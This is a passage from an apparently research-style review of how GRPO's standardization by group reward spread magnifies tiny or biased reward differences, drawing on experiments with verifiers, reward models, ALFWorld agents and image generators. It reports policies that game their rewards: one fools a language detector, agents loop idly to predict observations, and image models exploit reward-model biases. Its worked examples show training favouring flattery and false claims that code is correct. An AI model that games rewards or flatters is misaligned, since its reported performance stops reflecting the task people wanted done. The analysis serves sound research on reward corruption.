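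In a further set of runs, Plesner and colleagues independently decided for each group whether to turn every pass into a fail and whether to turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these happens, all the test scores become equal and the signal disappears; if both happen, the signal reverses. At a rate of 10% for each, 81% of groups keep their advantages, 18% lose them and 1% have the wrong sign. The average advantage is 0.8A_i, the same as for whole-group flips at 10%, but the variance is half as large. At 40% for each, the best checkpoint reached 0.851, compared with an average of 0.817 for whole-group flips at 40%. This is consistent with erasing a group's signal doing less harm than reversing it, but the 0.851 comes from a single seed.

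Errors from real judges did more harm in one case. Qwen3 8B finished at 0.869 when a 30-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and finished at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each judge was used in one run. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. Nobody measured how much of either judge's error was shared within a group, so these runs can't separate the effect of sharing from that of accuracy.

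### Errors that repeat

The protection from averaging also depends on drawing new reward flips each time training visits a problem. A wrong answer key causes the same error on every visit. If no response matches the wrong key, all responses in the group get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. If some responses match it, every visit reinforces the wrong answer, and later visits don't correct it.

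Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every response in some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there. But an error that affects nearly every response can stop being shared within a group as soon as one response avoids it. They tested this with a verifier that rejected any answer in English. It initially rejected almost every correct answer, but gave full reward to correct answers in other languages, so the error penalized English in the few groups that contained such an answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B instead learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a clean verifier.

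Wrong acceptances can spread until the whole group shares them. In another experiment, the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the correct sum. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Rewards were then identical within almost all groups, and accuracy levelled off below its value under clean rewards. The error was response-specific at first, and it trained the policy to give approximate answers. Once every response exploited it, the error did no further harm, but it also left no reward differences for the policy to learn from.

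This explains why an occasional accurate check helped so much. Using the correct verifier on one step in ten mostly restored learning in the runs that had levelled off. On the other nine steps, the faulty verifier gave nearly everything the same reward and so contributed little to the updates. The same schedule only slightly delayed the collapse of the policy rewarded for the word "python", which needed the correct verifier on every second step.

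### Offsets and bonuses in a reward model

Reward models produce offsets that are shared across responses to the same prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired responses with mismatched prompts, swapping one wrong prompt for another changed a response's score about as much as swapping the response did. The five human ratings that HelpSteer2 gives each response explained 6% to 33% of the variance in the models' scores between prompts, compared with 31% to 42% within prompts. The unexplained variance isn't all error, since five ratings don't capture everything about a response, but the gap suggests that the between-prompt differences GRPO subtracts are less informative than the within-prompt differences it keeps.

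Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male, and kept the 1,737 pairs for which this should make no difference to the answer. They sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and used only those without demographic words that would need changing to fit the other prompt. A Skywork reward model then scored the identical text twice, once with its own prompt and once with the other prompt in the pair.

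The table shows how much higher a response scored with the white or male prompt than with the black or female one.

| | Average difference | Response written for white/male prompt | Response written for black/female prompt | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.09 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.15 |

The white prompt received the higher score in 69.0% of the comparisons and the male prompt in 73.8%. Demir and colleagues separate the score difference into two parts. The average of the two middle columns is a constant preference of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. Half the gap between those columns is a bonus that a response receives with the prompt it was written for. For race, the bonus is 0.09, so the difference is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 for responses to white prompts and 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15 for responses to black prompts.

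The constant preference is a shared offset, so it cancels in GRPO. Demir and colleagues argue that the bonus doesn't cancel, since it shows that the reward model prefers content tailored to the person in the prompt. However, the bonus affects training only if some responses in a group are more tailored than others and score higher for it. That seems likely, but the table reports only averages, not how much the bonus varies within a group.

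Their training runs suggest that it varies enough to matter. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations without references to people, then trained it for 1,000 steps with standardized GRPO. To compare responses written for two demographic groups, they swapped the demographic words and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before GRPO, the scores were almost equal. Afterward, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to the responses written for the person in the prompt. Average reward rose, but language-model judges rated the responses less consistent across demographic groups in their advice, their tone and the competence they assumed.

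Demir and colleagues then added a term to the reward that penalizes this gap. It compares both sets of responses under the same prompt, so the constant preference can't affect the comparison. The term kept the remaining gap between 0.41 and 0.97 points and improved the judges' scores, while reducing reward only slightly. Bias still grew, but more slowly. Since the policy and the reward model were otherwise the same, this result supports their explanation that ordinary GRPO was learning from differences within each group. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from the effects of the reward model's other preferences.

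## How does dividing by the group's spread enlarge a small corrupted difference?

When all the clean rewards in a group are equal, only the corrupted difference remains after GRPO subtracts the mean. The group's spread is then proportional to that difference, so dividing by the spread removes the size of the error from the advantages. A bonus of 0.01 for one response produces practically the same advantages as a bonus of 1.

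### Why the size of the error drops out

When every response in a group has the same clean reward, subtracting the mean leaves only the response-specific corruption:

r_i − mean = δ(b_i − b̄)

If k of the G responses carry the overrated feature, b̄ = k/G. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the b_i. The group spread is then δσ_b. Leaving the stabilizer aside for the moment, the standardized advantage is

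A_i = δ(b_i − b̄) / (δσ_b) = (b_i − b̄) / σ_b

which does not contain δ. If δ is negative, the signs reverse and the sizes stay the same.

For k ones and G − k zeros, σ_b = √(k(G − k))/G. Responses with the feature have b_i − b̄ = (G − k)/G, and the others have −k/G. Dividing by σ_b gives

- √((G − k)/k) for each response with the feature
- −√(k/(G − k)) for each response without it

The advantages depend only on how many responses carry the feature. In a group of eight they are:

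| Responses with the feature | Their advantage | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) gives these expressions for right-or-wrong rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives them for any group with two distinct reward values. Therefore, if one of eight equally good responses gets a stray bonus, the advantages are the same as for one right answer and seven wrong ones.

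*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* proves a version of this result for errors that vary in size, in groups of agent runs that have all failed their task. Each run still earns a small bonus λs_i, where s_i measures how well the agent predicted what it would observe next and λ is a coefficient set by the developer. If this bonus accounts for nearly all of the spread, the advantage tends to (s_i − s̄)/σ_s, and λ cancels. The runs also incur a small penalty for invalid actions. If the penalty accounts for nearly all of the spread, the advantages follow the penalty, and λ again drops out. λ matters only when the bonus and the penalty contribute similar amounts to the spread, because it then sets their relative weight.

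### Seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81

Suppose a reward model gives seven responses 0.80 and the eighth 0.81, and the extra 0.01 is an error. The mean is 0.80125, so if GRPO only subtracts the mean, the eighth response gets an advantage of 0.00875 and each of the others gets −0.00125. The group's spread, measured as the population standard deviation, is about 0.0033. Dividing by it multiplies every advantage by about 300, which gives the eighth response 2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

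By comparison, when one answer in eight is right and the rewards are 1 and 0, division only triples the advantages. The response with the stray 0.01 gets one hundredth of the right answer's advantage under mean-only GRPO, but both get an advantage of 2.65 under standardized GRPO.

Dividing by the group's spread enlarges the advantages when the spread is below 1 and shrinks them when it is above 1. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a spread of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage.

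### Intended differences lose their size too

The same algebra applies to reward differences that a developer chose carefully. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trains search agents that may answer a question or abstain. When the evidence for an answer is available, a correct answer supported by it earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. An agent that maximizes its expected reward should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), or about 9% for a λ of 0.1. But in a group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the rewards are 0 and −λ, and standardization gives the abstentions the same advantage for every positive λ. A penalty of 0.1 therefore pushes the agent towards abstaining as hard as a penalty of 10 would. With standardized GRPO and a λ of 0.1, the agents soon abstained on most of the questions they could have answered.

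He and colleagues let the user state a required accuracy in the prompt, and they penalize wrong answers more when it is higher. The penalty is 0.11 for a required accuracy of 10% and 9 for 90%. Normalization removes this 81-fold difference in any group with only two distinct rewards. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve some of it, and such groups were rare in their training runs.

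Shrinking a corrupted reward is therefore not a reliable fix. Suppose a developer finds that a formatting bonus is reinforcing the wrong responses and cuts it from 0.1 to 0.01. The cut reduces the bonus's effect in groups where the clean rewards differ widely, but it leaves the advantages almost unchanged in groups where the clean rewards are tied.

### How much the stabilizer helps

The stabilizer ε stops the cancellation from being exact. With it, the advantage becomes

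A_i = [(b_i − b̄)/σ_b] · [δσ_b / (δσ_b + ε)]

The first factor is the advantage without the stabilizer ε, and the second is the fraction of it that remains once ε is added. That fraction is one half when the corruption's spread δσ_b equals ε. The next table shows the results for a group of eight with one overrated response and ε = 0.000001, which *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives as its training framework's default.

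| Bonus δ | Group spread | Share of the full advantage | Enlargement over mean-only GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 99.97% | 302 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.000033 | 97% | 29,000 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000033 | 77% | 232,000 times |
| 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 50% | 502,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000033 | 25% | 751,000 times |

A stabilizer of 0.000001 caps the enlargement at a factor of a million, which is almost no protection. An overrated response's advantage falls below half of the 2.65 it would have without the stabilizer only if the response is overrated by less than about 0.000003.

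Many reward sources can't produce differences that small. If the reward is the share of 100 unit tests passed, the smallest possible difference is 0.01. If a reward model outputs scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, two different scores between 0.5 and 1 are at least 0.0039 apart. The stabilizer does suppress rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, which are about 0.00000006 for rewards of this size.

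### The largest possible advantage

Standardization limits how large any one advantage can become. With the population standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group sum to G, and the advantages themselves sum to zero. If one response has advantage A, the others sum to −A, and their squares add up to at least A²/(G − 1). Therefore

A² + A²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |A| ≤ √(G − 1)

With the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages sum to G − 1 instead, and the limit is (G − 1)/√G. An advantage reaches the limit when one response differs and all the others tie. The response with 0.81 in the example above therefore has the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

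| Group size | Limit, population standard deviation | Limit, sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 7.88 |

PyTorch's standard-deviation function defaults to the sample version and NumPy's to the population version. Among papers, He et al. use the population version, while *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample version to calculate the effect of adding artificial zero-reward responses to a group of right answers. Adding one artificial zero to seven tied right answers gives the zero an advantage of −2.47 and each right answer an advantage of 0.35.

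The limit on an advantage's size depends on how many rewards the software standardizes together, which can exceed the number of responses. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, each group consisted of four agent runs of up to 50 steps. The framework treated every step as a separate sample and standardized up to 200 rewards at once, which raised the limit from 1.5 to about 14. The paper reports advantages of 5 to 9, well above the limit for four rewards.

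### Groups of two

In a group of two responses, the rewards lie equally far above and below their mean, and the population standard deviation equals that distance. The advantages are therefore 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. As Gao and colleagues note, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference. Scores of 0.80 and 0.81 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

Apart from exact ties, corruption in a group of two therefore has either no effect or the largest possible one. If the clean rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, adding 0.01 to the worse response leaves the advantages at −1 and 1. If they are 0.800 and 0.805, the same addition reverses both advantages. Mean-only GRPO also reverses the order in the second case, but its advantages are only 0.0025 and −0.0025.

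Because standardizing discards the size of the reward difference, it can also change which responses training favours on average. Suppose many groups pair a flattering response with a plain one. The plain response is better by 1 in 40% of the pairs, the two are equally good in the rest, and the reward model always adds 0.01 for flattery. Mean-only GRPO gives the flattering responses an average advantage of −0.195, so training discourages flattery. Standardized GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 in 60% of the pairs and −1 in the other 40%, for an average of 0.2. Training now encourages flattery, because every pair counts equally and the flattering response scores higher in most of them.

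In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a reward with a similar trade-off. A model that inspects a faulty program can call it correct, for a guaranteed reward of b, or offer an input to expose the fault, for a reward of r if the input works and 0 otherwise. If an attempt works with probability p, its expected reward is higher when pr exceeds b. Bottman and Oblomkov train with mean-only GRPO and note that dividing by the spread moves this threshold. In a group of one attempt and one false claim, as long as r exceeds b, the attempt's standardized advantage is 1 when it works and −1 when it fails, so training favours attempts only if p is above one half. With p = 0.4, r = 2 and b = 0.5, attempts have an average reward of 0.8 against 0.5 for the false claim, yet standardized GRPO would reinforce the false claim.

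### Very easy and very hard prompts

The best-known criticism of the division applies even when rewards are correct. Liu and colleagues call it a *question-level difficulty bias*. When almost all responses to a question are right, or almost all are wrong, the rewards have a small spread, and dividing by it gives that question more weight in the update. They note that reinforcement learning methods commonly normalize advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, repeats the criticism and adds that dividing by a small spread can make gradients unstable.

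Bay and Yearick quantify the extra weight. For right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. For a large group with success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). A prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time therefore has 44% of the influence of one that it solves half the time, compared with 19% without the division. Evenly split prompts have the most influence under both methods, but the difference is smaller with the division. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the training signal from extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. The extra weight can also be useful, because it strengthens learning from rare successes on hard problems.

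The same bias is more extreme in near-tied groups with graded rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a group of eight, the spread is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* concludes that dividing by a spread in this range stays within a factor of 1.51 of multiplying by a constant. Graded rewards have no such minimum for a nonzero spread. The paper trains recommenders on the choices of several people and considers a reward that averages over those people. If one list in a group contains an item that just one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain no named items, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. The paper describes this as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

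Extending Bay and Yearick's calculation to a bonus of size δ gives an update proportional to σ_b with the division and to δσ_b² without it. These values are 0.33 and 0.0011 for the group with seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81, and 0.5 and 0.25 for a group split evenly between right and wrong responses. Ignoring differences in the responses' gradients, the near-tied group has 66% of the evenly split group's influence with the division and 0.4% without it.

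### Random noise in near-tied groups

The division also makes updates noisier when the rewards contain random error. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, write each reward as the response's expected reward plus an error with mean zero and variance v. Let V be the variance of the resulting rewards over all responses that the policy might give to the prompt, and let K be the number of responses sampled. They prove that if GRPO divides by √V, the expected squared error of the prompt's gradient estimate is at least

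(1/K) · (v/V) · E[ ‖∇ log π(y)‖² ]

Without the division, the same argument gives v in place of v/V. Dividing therefore raises this minimum more the smaller V is.

The increase is limited because V includes the noise, so v/V can't exceed 1. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so that v is 0.0001. If the expected rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, v/V is about 0.01. If their standard deviation is also 0.01, v/V is 0.5, and if the expected rewards are all equal, v/V is 1. Without the division, the corresponding factor is 0.0001 in all three cases. When the expected rewards are equal, the advantages consist entirely of noise, but they are as large as they would be if the responses really differed in quality.

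The bound describes real training only approximately, because it uses the true variance V, while GRPO divides by the spread of the few rewards it has sampled. The bound also leaves out directed corruption, such as a consistent bonus for flattery, because that bonus is part of a flattering response's expected reward and adds nothing to v.

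## What happened in training runs where the clean rewards were nearly tied?

In the most direct test, a bonus worth at most a hundredth of the task reward caused agents trained with standardized GRPO to collapse, and removing only the division by the group's standard deviation prevented it. The same change brought modest gains in a test on chat responses scored by a learned reward model, though nobody measured whether near-tied groups were responsible. Image generators have failed in ways that fit the same explanation, but the proposed remedies either kept the division or changed other things along with it.

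### A small bonus among failed attempts

The agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Each group had four attempts at the same task, each limited to 50 steps. A successful attempt scored 10 points and a failed one scored 0, with 0.1 subtracted for each invalid action.

In the paper, Yu Wang added a bonus for predicting the next observation. At every step the agent predicted features such as its location and whether it would see any objects, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The bonus was λ times the change in this score since the previous step, with λ usually set to 0.1. Over an attempt these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so at that setting the total bonus can't exceed 0.1.

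That is small beside a reward of 10, but when all four attempts fail, their task rewards are tied at 0, and only the bonus and the penalty for invalid actions distinguish one step from another.

Eleven runs kept this bonus throughout and divided by the group spread without any safeguard, and all eleven collapsed. They covered three sizes of Qwen3 and groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose to 34% by training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By then the agent predicted its next observation perfectly and used all 50 steps of every attempt.

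In a replay, a smaller collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. An agent that stays put and repeats itself can easily predict what it will see. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that minimizes surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.

The collapse also reinforced itself, because as successes became rarer, more groups contained only failures and the bonus determined more of the training. In the run with eight attempts per group, the share of groups without a success rose from between 50% and 60% to 100%, which left the policy no successes to learn from. Yu Wang switched one collapsed model to mean-only GRPO 70 steps after its first zero. The advantages shrank to about 0.1, but the model didn't complete a single test task in another 50 training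 steps.

### Why the advantages were so large

Reducing the bonus made no visible difference, as expected if δ cancels in tied groups. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, and final success was 1%, 0% and 1%.

The advantages could get this large because the software standardized the rewards of up to 200 steps together. When most of these steps have the same reward, the few that differ lie many standard deviations from the mean.

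Suppose prediction accuracy changes on only 4 of 200 steps, twice from 0 to 1 and twice back again. With λ = 0.1, two steps have a reward of 0.1, two have −0.1 and the other 196 have 0. The mean is 0 and the spread is

√(4 × 0.1² / 200) = 0.014

so the four steps get advantages of about ±7.1. If each rise and the fall after it belong to the same attempt, the total bonus for every attempt is zero. The limit on the total therefore gives no protection, because the software standardizes the individual steps. With λ = 0.01, both the rewards and the spread are ten times smaller, and the advantages are still ±7.1.

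All the main runs pooled steps in this way, so they don't show how bad the collapse would be if the software standardized one total reward per attempt, which would limit each advantage to 1.5.

Comparing the three values of λ can't show on its own that the bonus caused the collapse, because λ also drops out when the penalty for invalid actions dominates the spread of rewards. The logs don't record how much each term contributed. Better evidence is that the baseline runs, which had the same penalty and the same division by the spread but no bonus, never collapsed.

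### Removing only the division

The key comparison changed only whether the software divides by the group spread. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The late-training figures average six checks on 32 games each, and the final figures come from a separate test on 140 games.

| Added reward | Division by spread | Late in training | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5% | 42.9% |
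| None | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction bonus | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction bonus | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Prediction bonus, all-failure groups dropped | Yes | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Random noise with the same variance | Yes | 23.4% | – |

In the final test, adding the bonus lowered performance by 42 percentage points when GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation and by 5 points when it did not. The 5-point difference is within the test's uncertainty, so there is no sign that the bonus helped or harmed the agents trained without the division. The reward for a success was at least a hundred times the bonus on any one step, and mean-only GRPO preserves that ratio.

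Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, even though the division by the standard deviation remained. This supports the idea that the collapse required tied task rewards. The agents did somewhat worse than with mean-only GRPO, perhaps because the filter discarded 23% to 77% of the data at each step.

Other training algorithms fit the same pattern. GiGPO collapsed. It is a variant of GRPO that adds finer groups but still divides by a within-group spread. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by a group's spread, reached 37.5% and 40.6% with the bonus. REINFORCE++ reached 48.4%. It standardizes its advantages over the whole batch, where successes on other tasks keep the spread from becoming tiny.

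In WebShop, a simulated online shop, success was 60.4% without the bonus, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with the bonus but without the division. The link to near ties is weaker here because WebShop gives partial credit between 0 and 1, so groups with exactly tied task rewards are less common, and because the agents failed from the start of training. Yu Wang suggests that differences in the bonus outweighed differences in the task score, but nobody measured this.

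The study lists 74 training runs, with predictions registered before the runs finished, and some of the predictions were wrong. Most settings had only one seed. The ordinary ALFWorld baseline had three, which finished at 49.5%, 39.1% and 51.6%, so a ten-point gap between single runs could come from the seed alone. A fall from about 50% to zero is far too large for that, and it recurred with a second seed. Still, all the main comparisons come from one researcher, one family of models and one kind of bonus.

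### Amplified noise and amplified bias

The last row of the table shows how random corruption differs from directed corruption. Yu Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied as much from step to step but that the agent couldn't influence. The division enlarged these numbers in the same way. Success fell to 23.4%, about half the baseline, but never got stuck at zero. Noise in tied groups pushed the policy in inconsistent directions, while the prediction bonus kept pushing it towards the same behaviour.

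A bonus can also stop affecting training once every response earns it. In another run, the agent received a bonus for reporting confidence in its own predictions. It soon reported high confidence at every step, so every response got the same bonus and subtracting the mean removed it. Late in training, the success rate was 49.5% both with and without the bonus. In the final test, it was 38.6% with the bonus and 42.9% without, a difference within the uncertainty.

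The agent's prediction accuracy kept fluctuating until the agent had stopped doing the task. If the agent had reached perfect accuracy early and stayed there, the prediction bonus would also have become constant. The damage therefore depended on how long rewards kept differing within a group and on whether the rewarded behaviour conflicted with the task.

### Chat responses scored by a reward model

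Learned reward models produce near ties of a less extreme kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as a true value f plus independent noise with variance τ². The squared group spread is then approximately

σ² ≈ Var(f) + τ²

After the division, the advantages in every group have a variance of 1, and noise makes up τ²/(Var(f) + τ²) of that variance. The division multiplies a group's signal and noise by the same number, so the proportion of noise within the group stays the same, but it changes how much the noisy groups count.

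For example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on two prompts, while the true values have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. Noise then makes up 1% of the variance in the first group and 80% in the second. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives both groups equal weight, so noise makes up about 40% of the total variance. Without the division, the first group has about 80 times the weight of the second, and noise makes up 2% of the total.

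Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt. A learned reward model scored each response's quality. In two further pairs of runs, they multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group, in wording for one pair and in meaning for the other. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses with a reference model's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates, with 95% intervals for Arena-Hard.

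| Reward | AlpacaEval, division | AlpacaEval, no division | Arena-Hard, division | Arena-Hard, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% (57.6–65.6) | 68.1% (64.6–70.8) |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% (62.0–68.9) | 71.9% (68.6–75.5) |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% (66.4–73.7) | 68.8% (65.5–71.7) |

Results were better without the division in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the last pair on Arena-Hard, where the win rate fell by 0.9 points, much less than the width of the intervals. Those intervals cover only uncertainty in the evaluation. Each setting had one training run, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

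The comparisons isolate the effect of the division, but they don't show that near ties cause it. Li and colleagues didn't report how narrow the reward spreads were within groups or whether the gains came from groups with narrow spreads. Removing the division also changed the average size of the advantages. Common optimizers largely cancel a uniform change in scale, but the KL penalty had a fixed weight, so it may have restrained the two models to different degrees. A run with mean-only advantages rescaled to the same average size would have separated these effects.

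Removing the division by the group's standard deviation can improve training even when the rewards are accurate, so an improvement doesn't prove that the rewards contained errors. *AlphaBet* (2026) compared forecasting agents whose training differed only in this division. Agents trained with it gave probabilities that were too extreme, although they picked the right outcome about as often as agents trained without it. The reward was a correct scoring rule for forecasts, so the harm came from the division distorting an accurate reward.

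On competition mathematics, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, removing the division by the standard deviation barely changed average accuracy across four benchmarks, from 23.4% to 23.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise in the rewards. But the right-or-wrong rewards alone would explain it, because their spread in a group of eight is never tiny but nonzero. The experiment also used a different base model, so it is a weak test of whether noise is what matters.

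*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar gain with graded rewards for open-ended tasks. Training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak reward. But that version also multiplied every advantage by 6, as the division would in a group with a spread of about 0.17, so the comparison was between a fixed scaling factor and a variable one. The comparison also used the training reward to measure improvement, so it can't show whether the policy was exploiting errors in that reward.

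Removing the division can also do harm. In a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* (2026), 76% of outputs had the correct format with the division and none did without it, averaged over five runs.

### Image generators and the "illusory advantage"

The same formula can train image generators, with each group made up of images for one prompt instead of responses. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with standardized GRPO and eight images per prompt. Their reward models scored one image at a time and gave very similar scores to images for the same prompt.

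The reward scores kept rising during training while the images got worse. With the reward model UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, they became heavily oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an *illusory advantage*, a large advantage produced by dividing a negligible difference in score by a very small group spread. A reward model's slight bias toward dark images could then influence training as much as a real difference in quality.

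The results for the two reward models fit this account, since HPSv2's scores had the smaller spread and images deteriorated sooner in training with it. But the two models differ in many other ways, and a policy can exploit a biased reward model even without division by the group's standard deviation. No run removed only that division, so these experiments don't show that it caused the failure.

The evidence for the deterioration is also mostly visual. Average scores on three automatic measures of image quality that were not used in training rose after training with either reward model. On the paper's own benchmark of how well images match their prompts, training with HPSv2 lowered the score from 61.3 to 58.8, but training with UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6.

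### Win rates in place of scores

Wang and colleagues propose replacing scores with *win rates*. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the fraction of the other images it beats. They expect this to help because win rates run from 0 to 1 and so are much more spread out than the original scores.

Win rates can change standardized advantages only by changing the relative distances between images. The larger spread can't be the reason, because the method still divides by it. Multiplying every score by 100 would also increase the spread, but the advantages would stay the same. The next table compares the highest-scoring image's advantage in three groups of eight, with win rates computed from the scores and ties not counted as wins.

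| Scores | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.800, one at 0.810 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.800, 0.801, and so on up to 0.807 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.800, 0.801, and so on up to 0.806, and one at 0.850 | 2.63 | 1.53 |

Win rates give protection only in the third group, where one image stands out from a set of images that already differ from one another, and not in the first two, where the differences are tiny. In a group of two, win rates would change nothing because standardization then keeps only the sign of the difference, as Gao and colleagues noted.

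To test the switch to win rates by itself, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates and kept the division. The images became much less dark, and the benchmark score rose from 63.6 to 64.3. The simple version of the illusory-advantage account doesn't predict this, because a tiny difference in score can still decide which image wins. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is the effect in the third row. An extremely dark image with an unusually high score no longer gets a larger advantage than an ordinary winner, which would weaken the push toward extreme darkness.

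Replacing the converted scores with a judge built for pairwise comparison raised the benchmark score much further, to 69.5. Better judgments from the new judge accounted for 5.1 of the 5.8 points gained over training on the original scores. Using win rates accounted for the other 0.7, though it may have done more to prevent the darkening.

A biased judge could still mislead this method. Suppose a group contains eight equally good images, one of them darker than the rest, and the judge always prefers the darker image but otherwise chooses at random. The dark image has a win rate of 1 in a group that averages 0.5, and its advantage is typically about 2. If the judge prefers it in only 60% of comparisons, its advantage averages about 0.5. The advantage now depends on how consistently the judge prefers darkness rather than how strongly, so a very slight preference that decides every close comparison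 would have nearly the same effect as a strong one.

Wang and colleagues tested how the method handles errors by reversing each comparison with 10% probability. The benchmark score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random reversals don't favour any particular kind of image, so this result is little evidence of how the method would perform with a consistently biased judge.

### Shrinking the small differences

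*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a group of four images scored 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 with another scored 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Standardized GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, although the smaller differences are more likely to be noise.

Their method first subtracts the group mean, which leaves a difference Δr for each image, and then uses

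A = sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1+γ)

where γ is a positive constant. Finally, it divides by a spread computed over the whole batch. Mean-only GRPO would make the advantages in the first group ten times as large as those in the second. With γ = 1, the ratio becomes a hundred. Small errors therefore lose influence, but an error large enough to produce an unusually high score gains it.

Sun and colleagues compared this method with DanceGRPO, a version of standardized GRPO for image generators. The rewards were HPSv2.1 and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The table shows the results on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, and on UniGenBench++, a broader benchmark.

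| Model and benchmark | Before training | Standardized GRPO | Super-linear shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

The two methods differed most on GenEval with FLUX.1 Dev, where standardized GRPO made the model much worse and the new method kept it about level. With the older and much smaller Stable Diffusion model, standardized GRPO worked nearly as well as the new method. Small score differences presumably occur with both models, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always lead to failure. A weaker generator may have more real improvements for the reward models to detect.

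The new method replaces division by the group spread with division by the batch spread and also applies the power function. Sun and colleagues argue mathematically that removing the group division alone wouldn't separate signal from noise well enough, but they report no run with only that change. Their results therefore can't show how much of the damage on FLUX.1 Dev came from the group division. On long prompts, even the new method left the model slightly worse than before training.

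## What happens when rewards are only right or wrong?

When rewards can only be 0 or 1, dividing by the group spread can't turn a tiny error into a large one, because every error is already as large as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Errors are most dangerous in groups whose answers are all wrong or all right. The policy learns nothing from such a group if the verifier is correct, but a single mistaken verdict gives one response an advantage of the largest possible size. The harm depends mainly on whether the mistakes favour something the policy can learn to produce.

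### How far each group moves the policy

Suppose a verifier passes k of the G responses in a group. The group spread is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

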